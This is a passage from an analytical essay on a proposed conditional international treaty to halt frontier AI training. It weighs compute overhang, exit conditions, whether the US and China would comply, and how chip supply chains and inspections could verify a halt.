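The usual answer to overhang is to lift the halt in stages. Finke expects any agreement that caps training compute to raise the cap gradually. If a ten-year halt had left developers with 16 times as much computing power per dollar, doubling the cap every six months would spread the increase over two years, with audits in between. Models would still improve faster during those two years than if there had been no halt, and governments would be under pressure to hurry. MIRI's draft would reduce the build-up by restricting research. The company pauses of 2026 were too short to be evidence either way, since at the rate above, computing power per dollar rises less than 1% in 11 days.

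David Manheim, who wanted a pause until regulators were ready, changed his mind on some points during the debate. He mostly accepted Barnett's claim that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but he didn't accept that governments would keep a policy indefinitely after everyone had agreed it was irrelevant. His objection is a good one if people agree that AI has become safe, but it doesn't help if they still disagree, as they probably would after a halt.

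Barnett also argued that a long pause would either collapse, releasing the overhang, or need increasingly harsh international pressure to maintain, because training a dangerous model gets cheaper every year. Belrose thought that a successful treaty would require some degree of global tyranny. Manheim replied that many treaties have done some good without working perfectly, and that none has led to tyranny so far. *Pause For Thought* says the treaty would more likely fail, since voters who supported a ban on frontier training would turn against it once it affected their laptops.

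If that is right, the third step is wrong, because the halt would end when governments could no longer enforce it. But this would not reassure pause advocates, because AI might be no safer by then.

### A ban that says what would lift it

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), which Tegmark defended in his debate with Dean Ball, would reverse the treaty's order by banning superintelligence first and lifting the ban only once two conditions hold: scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. By mid-2026 the statement's website showed more than 71,000 signatures.

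The Statement is clearer than the treaty about how a prohibition would end, but its second condition also makes a ban harder to lift. Restrictions under the treaty would depend only on risk, while the Statement would keep a system illegal if the public disliked it, even if every scientist considered it safe.

Neither condition is precise, because the Statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or who would measure public support. One reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Mowshowitz defends the wording because he sees the Statement as a way to make it widely known that many people oppose building superintelligence under present circumstances, not as a detailed policy. That is a fair defence of a petition, but the parties to a treaty would need to know what the conditions required.

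When the Statement came out, Ball objected most to its safety condition, "until proven safe", because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under such a rule. He said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, because he had assumed the condition was a compromise to attract people like Ball.

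*Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* discusses people who refuse to sign because they wouldn't support a permanent ban or don't believe one is possible. It replies that many people think a temporary ban is just as impossible. It also mentions adding "until it's actually safe to proceed", but says this is inconvenient in a one-sentence statement. A treaty has room for such a clause, so its drafters have less excuse for leaving it out.

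### Writing the exit in advance

Finke looked at how eight international agreements end, including treaties on nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer. None sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They deal mostly with states that want to leave early. Under the default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if a treaty has no exit clause, a state usually can't withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it, and otherwise the treaty ends only when all of them agree. If negotiators adopted the Observatory's recommendations without adding anything, the treaty itself might therefore be permanent, although a particular halt could still end.

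Finke then compared seven ways of relaxing or ending limits on AI. He graded them on how accurately the condition tracks the real risk, how easily the parties could verify it, how much sovereignty it leaves to states, and how much precedent it has.

| Way out | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
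| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Only progress in safety and preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy, but it is hard to define. The parties could ask a council of experts whether ending the limits would make extinction substantially more likely over, say, the next 25 years. Finke expects states to dislike this, because the council might be more or less cautious than they are. They could instead ask the council whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, but there is no agreed list.

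His medium grade for a period without incidents looks generous. By his own account, a clean record under restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them, and someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause incidents on purpose. One database he cites counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them involving malicious actors, so the condition would have to count only serious incidents.

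Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic damage to society. If the parties hadn't accepted any conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The notice period is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

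His plan assumes that limits apply from the first day, so under a dormant treaty the five-year term would have to begin with the halt. If it began when states signed and a model met the trigger in the fourth year, the halt would last only one year. One advantage of a dormant treaty is that the new organisation could start writing exit conditions years before anyone needed them, while the companies affected were still free to train and had less reason to contest the wording.

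Exit conditions address the third step by giving the treaty a way out, which the published version lacks, without giving up the demand for safety. They don't address the second step, since a condition that nobody can meet leaves the ban in place.

An expiry date fully answers the third step, because the halt ends whatever happens, but it gives up the principle that development should resume only when it is safe. Developers could also spend the last year buying chips and preparing training runs, so the jump from the overhang would come on a known date. Negotiators would still have to decide what happens if the parties can't agree on an extension. If the halt lapses by default, one government can restart the race by voting against an extension, and if it continues by default, one government can make it permanent. Opponents of regulation will want the first rule and pause advocates the second,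 because they disagree about the burden of proof.

Proponents who point to the exemption for narrow AI concede that the halt might last forever and argue only that it would cover less than critics suggest. The exemption does not help people who want general systems more capable than today's, and they have the strongest reason to object that the treaty is a permanent ban.

### Whether a lasting halt would be a mistake

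Some supporters of a halt accept this objection and see nothing wrong with a permanent ban. They say nobody should build a system until someone can show that it is safe, however long that takes. Finke notes that some authors want humanity never to develop certain levels of AI. An agreement based on that view would need no exit. Yampolskiy's argument also implies a permanent ban, because if control is impossible, nobody will ever be able to prove that a system is safe.

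This reply is consistent, but it depends on building AI being riskier than going without it. *Pause For Thought* doubts that it is. It puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance that humanity without AI will be dead or in severe decline within a century at more than 50%, mostly because of engineered diseases and political decay. It still favours short, well-timed pauses, since these could reduce the first danger without adding much to the second. Both numbers are guesses, and someone who thought civilisation could manage without advanced AI would reach the opposite conclusion about a permanent halt.

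The reply also weakens Barten's argument that people who disagree about the danger can all sign the treaty. Governments that hope to eventually build very powerful AI would be less willing to sign if the treaty's supporters said openly that the halt might never end.

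## Whether rivals would halt too

Even a government that trusted the institutes and could accept a long halt would want its rivals to halt too. Opponents of regulation doubt that rivals would, arguing that a halt binds only the states that obey it, so the most careful country would fall behind the least careful. One critic has made this objection to a conditional halt in particular.

In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (2026), Muhammad Amir, an international relations researcher at Deakin University, sets aside a freeze on all AI. He addresses what he considers the strongest version of the idea, a coordinated slowdown of the most capable systems once they cross agreed risk thresholds, which is close to the Observatory's treaty. He thinks it fails because each state would have to give up an advantage today without being able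 to confirm that its rival had too. He doubts that Washington would accept a freeze it couldn't check in Beijing, or that Beijing would stop while American companies were ahead. A June 2026 analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai also expressed suspicion of Anthropic's motives for proposing a pause.

Amir thinks nuclear arms control is a good model for an AI agreement's rules but a poor one for its enforcement. A warhead programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, while AI needs data, algorithms, computing power and talent, which are spread across the world economy. He points out that within a year of tighter American controls on advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips that the controls were meant to block. But the United States imposed those controls on an unwilling rival, so they are weak evidence about a treaty both countries had signed.

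Amir prefers restraints that benefit each side whatever the other does. One is a rule that a human must authorise any use of lethal force, since an army whose own systems escalate without permission endangers itself first. Another is a direct line between the major powers for when an automated system raises an alert. The direct line seems to need little trust, because nobody gains much by cheating on it. I'm less convinced about the rule on lethal force. Amir writes that AI shortens crisis decisions from hours to minutes, so an army that waited for human approval might lose to one that didn't. Neither measure would stop anyone from training a system that humans can't control.

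### The record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, from August 2026, draws a similar conclusion from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It responds to a proposal for an AI equivalent of the NPT and a bill to outlaw new AI computing capacity in the United States. The article counts five recognised nuclear states when the NPT was ratified and four more since. It credits American power with most of the restraint that did occur, because allies believed the United States would defend them. It argues that South Korea and Japan are now reconsidering because they are less sure of that protection.

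The count is right, but it is weak evidence of whether states keep their promises, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT. Of the states counted, only North Korea joined, and it announced its withdrawal in 2003, before its first nuclear test. About 190 states have joined, so very few members have gone on to build a bomb. The count also leaves out South Africa, which built nuclear weapons, dismantled them and then joined.

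This doesn't prove that the NPT caused the restraint. Many members never wanted a bomb, and the Free Beacon may well be right that American protection mattered more than the treaty for countries such as South Korea. But if so, states will give up a powerful weapon when they feel safe without it. Washington and Beijing can't protect each other that way, so each would need some other assurance, such as good evidence that the other had stopped.

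The NPT is a poor comparison for another reason, which favours the critics. It let the five leading powers keep their weapons and called for everyone else not to build any, whereas a conditional AI treaty would require the two leaders themselves to stop. The arms-control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer match, and an expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties.

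The Free Beacon also argues that it is too late, because Chinese hackers have already used a freely downloadable model to attack Taiwanese government websites. That is a serious problem for a treaty meant to keep today's hacking tools from malicious users, but less of one for a halt to training, which would leave existing models in use.

### What a finding of danger does to the incentives

The model that triggered the treaty's halt would probably be among the most capable in the world. Halting would mean giving up the largest advantage yet for the country that built it, and that country's government may not be willing to do so. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed the risks and said the United States had to keep upgrading its AI to stay ahead of China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026).

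A higher threshold for a pause would also leave the other parties less time to catch a cheat. *AI breakout time* takes its title from the debate over Iran's nuclear programme, where breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb. Because AI speeds up its own development, the last fifth of the way to dangerous capabilities should take less time than the fifth before it, so a party that broke a later pause could reach them sooner.

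The leading state could pause alone only for about as long as its lead lasts, which may be far too short. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how developers might divide their computing power during a slowdown, describes one case in which a useful pause needs 35.5 months but the lead allows only 12.

The rival might not continue at full speed, though. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. It estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models, for example by training on their answers. An American slowdown would give them fewer new models to learn from, so the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. However, the slowdown ChinaTalk discusses involves limits on computing power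 and delayed releases. If American companies stopped development completely, Chinese companies would probably catch up within about a year on these figures.

All this assumes that each state wants to continue if it can. A state that believes the finding has its own reason to stop, because a system that escaped control would harm the country that built it too. Suppose a state gains 10 by getting ahead and loses 10 by falling behind, and both states lose 100 if either one loses control of its system. If one state continues alone, the chance of losing control is 1% when the danger is low and 20% when it is high. If both continue, those chances rise to 1.25% and 25%. The table gives the average result for one of the two states.

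| What the two states do | Result if the danger is low | Result if the danger is high |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 |
| It continues and its rival halts | +8.9 | −12 |
| It halts and its rival continues | −10.9 | −28 |
| Both continue | −1.25 | −25 |

When the danger is low, each state does better by continuing whatever its rival does, which is the prisoner's dilemma the critics have in mind. When the danger is high, a state does better by halting if its rival has halted. If its rival continues, it should continue too, because halting would leave it behind and still exposed to the danger from the rival's system. Each state then has no reason to cheat while the other complies, but still fears being the only one to stop. Good inspection could reduce that fear.

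The less seriously a government takes the finding, the better the inspection has to be. With these numbers, a state that puts the danger at 20% should halt if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to do the same. A state that puts the danger at 10% would have to be about 87% sure. Below about 9%, it would gain by cheating even with proof that its rival had stopped, unless it expected to be punished later. The two governments would also have to believe the same evidence, and either might suspect the other's institute of exaggerating the danger to gain time.

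### What inspectors could check

The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists things that one party might want to confirm about another's AI, including details of a training run, safety test results and the amount of computing power in use. Amir is right that nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor, but frontier training needs many chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that anyone who wants to stop AI needs to target the chips.

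*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a narrow supply chain for AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. So few factories exist that governments could monitor them all or, in the worst case, stop production. A factory for frontier chips is currently too large and complex for a country to build in secret.

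*The Closing Window* (2026) says that chips already sold are much harder to track than new production. It warns that governments could also lose control of new production if someone invented a way to make AI chips without enormous factories.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to check what the chips are being used for. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors start by auditing the jobs that use the most computing power to see whether they are for research into more capable AI. This should catch a large, careless violation, but monitoring can't stop research or training on chips that inspectors don't know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a more careful cheat could develop new methods on a small hidden cluster and then use them on the big monitored one.

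A state could also train a model while claiming that its chips were only doing inference, which means running finished models for users. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets out three checks, any one of which would satisfy its author that inspectors could substantially slow hidden training:

- Proof that accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory.
- Wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy the progress a training run had accumulated.
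- Recomputing the chips' outputs strictly enough that less than 0.01% of their capacity could carry hidden messages between machines.

The author knew of no prototype that had reached any of these standards.

Another option is to limit how fast chips can communicate, so that nobody can combine enough of them for a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, but a limit on communication will become less useful as these training methods improve.

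Even perfect checks on training wouldn't stop AI from becoming more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that developers can get frontier-level results from a weaker model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. The state with more chips for inference could therefore pull ahead during a halt.

The concentrated chip supply chain could at least give other countries a reason to join. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes barring states without certified regulation of frontier AI from importing advanced chips. This would give an AI agreement a way to pressure states without relying on trust. It would be least effective against China, which has been trying to build its own supply chain for years.

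### A halt built into the chips

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would reduce the need to check what each chip is doing. Factories would switch from chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips, which would run approved models efficiently but lack operations that training needs. Governments would register the existing chips, monitor them and gradually retire them.

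*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (2026), by three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarises the paper's conclusion that a global pause on frontier training is feasible and could last a decade or more. Their main argument concerns scale. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, in a data centre larger than Central Park. Anyone breaking the pause to go well beyond Astra would have to hide an even larger operation. Fithian adds that OpenAI alone has more AI hardware than all of China.

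The conclusion depends most on the assumption that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part. The paper therefore answers only Amir's narrower claim that the two countries couldn't stop even if both wanted to, not critics who think one of them would never want to. That answer is incomplete because, according to Fithian, the verification tools are still under development. The plan also needs a nearly complete register of existing chips and strict monitoring of chip factories.

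The length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given model halved every year, repeating Astra's training would take about 100 chips after ten years instead of 100,000. If the computing power needed halved every two years, repeating the training would take about 3,100. A hidden cluster of 3,100 chips would be hard to find, and one of 100 much harder. A pause might slow these gains by leaving researchers with fewer chips for experiments, but it wouldn't end them.

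Eichengreen and colleagues expect states to comply partly because they would be in a repeated game, in which a state that cheats now loses the benefits of cooperation later. Suppose a government gains 1 from each year of mutual restraint and 5 from each year of secret training, but nothing once its rival finds out and the agreement collapses. If the government values each year 10% less than the one before, permanent compliance is worth 10 to it. Two years of undetected cheating are worth 9.5 and three years 13.6, so inspectors have about two years to catch it. If it values each year only half as much as the one before, compliance is worth 2, and it will cheat even if it is sure to be caught after a year. The three researchers therefore list impatient leaders among their caveats. The argument also depends on the game continuing after the cheating is discovered. A government that expected secret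 training to give it a decisive and permanent advantage would have little reason to fear losing its rival's cooperation.

The hardwired pause fits a conditional treaty less well than an immediate one. New hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace what is already in use, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Existing inference-only chips are still modest. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes one from the start-up Taalas with a single model built permanently into it. That model has only 8 billion parameters, and the company's speed claims had not been independently tested.

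If factories kept making ordinary AI chips until the trigger was met, the world's stock of training-capable chips would be largest when the halt began. For the first few years, the two governments would have to rely on monitoring those chips, which is the weakest part of verification today. Negotiators could reduce this problem by requiring states to register their chips and develop inference-only designs before the duty to halt took effect. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures.
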